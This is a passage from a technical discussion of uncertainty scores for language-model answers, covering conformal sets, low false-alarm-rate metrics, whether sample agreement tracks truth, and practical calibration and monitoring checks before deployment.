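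Conformal methods do not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues recommend them as a test of uncertainty scores, because a method that must return a set containing the true answer should have to return very large sets when the model is confidently wrong. This doesn't happen if the set contains only sampled answers, as in the method of Karimi and colleagues, because the guarantee then covers only correct answers that the model produced. For example, if all ten answers name Sydney as the capital of Australia, no set made from them can include Canberra.

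### Errors caught at a very low false-alarm rate

Chen and colleagues also object to AUROC because easy cases dominate it. An uncertainty score can have an AUROC of 0.80 and still give its lowest values to the most dangerous errors. In their alternative, the developer fixes a very low false-alarm rate, below 0.1% of correct answers, and reports what share of the errors the system still catches. They borrow this measure from research on privacy attacks, where an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty is serious even if it does no better than guessing on everyone else.

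In the answers that Arana and colleagues collected, flagging any disagreement catches 60% of errors but also flags 9.1% of correct answers. A cutoff of 0.6 lowers these figures to about 23% and 1.5%. The sample is too small to test a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because 0.1% of its 419 correct answers is less than one answer.

Conformal calibration limits the same false-alarm rate, so the proposal amounts to setting $\alpha$ to 0.001. That requires at least 999 correct calibration answers, and with exactly 999 the cutoff is the highest of their scores. This makes the measure a severe test of the comparison model, because a single question can set the cutoff. If strict entailment puts ten wordings of that question's right answer in ten groups, the cutoff becomes 2.303, the highest possible score, and the system never withholds an answer.

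Measuring how many errors a score catches at a very low false-alarm rate is less useful for finding confident errors, which is Chen and colleagues' goal. Such a low rate requires a very high cutoff, so the score catches only the errors where the answers vary most. A direct test is to count the wrong answers among those with the lowest scores, which gave 40 out of 421 above. Their other suggestion, computing AUROC only on the least uncertain questions, is closer to this test, but the result is always 0.5 when those questions all have a score of zero.

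### Belief and truth

One reply is that an uncertainty score should describe the model's confidence, so a confident error is a fault in the model, not in the score. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) builds a measure on this view. It defines a model's confidence in a statement as the share of the model's repeated answers that do not contradict the statement. It then compares that confidence with the model's wording, such as "probably" or "certainly". A model that gives the same wrong answer every time and sounds certain gets full marks. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, which means their wording matches their confidence only weakly.

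Chen and colleagues accept that a model's belief is worth measuring in research. But they argue that in deployment, a score that accurately reflects confidence in a false answer becomes "an accomplice to the error". They add that researchers already evaluate scores against correctness whenever they report AUROC.

The two positions suit different uses. Agreement between samples is the right standard for deciding how firmly a model should word its answer. A system that decides whether a doctor sees that answer also needs evidence about whether it is true, such as a retrieved document, a program that runs, or a classifier trained on graded answers. Relying on agreement alone can lead the system to reject good answers as well as accept wrong ones. Ilia and Aziz showed that samples can disagree because an ambiguous question has several good answers. Hoche and colleagues likewise warn against treating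 semantic disagreement as a direct measure of reliability, citing a separate 2026 analysis that also has Hoche as first author.

### Checks before use

The developer should first freeze and record everything that can change a score: the version of the answering model, the prompt, the temperature, the number of answers, the comparison model and its input format, the threshold, the algorithm, the order of the answers, the formula and its unit, and the rule for ties. Mismatches are easy to miss. In two of their runs, Pishehvar and colleagues built a store of past questions with one embedding model and searched it with another. The similarities dropped to between 0.01 and 0.03, and in one of those runs the method did worse than guessing. Their program now prints a warning when similarities are that low.

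The flip rate should be measured near the cutoff as well as overall. If 80% of questions score zero under every configuration, an overall flip rate of 5% means the decision changes for a quarter of the remaining questions. Counting the questions at the nearest possible score on each side of the cutoff shows how many would cross it together.

The developer has to recalibrate after any change. If only the grouping or the formula changed, they can reuse the stored answers and grades, but otherwise they need new ones. Some changes happen without notice, such as a provider's model update, so the developer also has to monitor the share of accepted answers. With 1,000 questions a week and 75% normally accepted, chance alone moves this share by about 1.4 percentage points, and a shift of 4 points or more is worth investigating. The accepted answers can also get worse while the share stays constant.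 The only way to notice this is to grade a random sample of them regularly, which also catches confident errors.

Finally, the simplest rule for questions on which defensible configurations disagree is to accept an answer only if all of them accept it and to send contested questions to a person. In the invented audit, one configuration accepted 60 answers, of which 83% were correct. Requiring both configurations to accept leaves 46 accepted answers, of which 87% are correct, and sends the 29 contested ones to a reviewer. This stricter rule needs its own calibration, because if each of two configurations accepts 90% of correct answers, the rule may accept as few as 80%. A developer who wants to keep 90% should calibrate each configuration to accept 95%.
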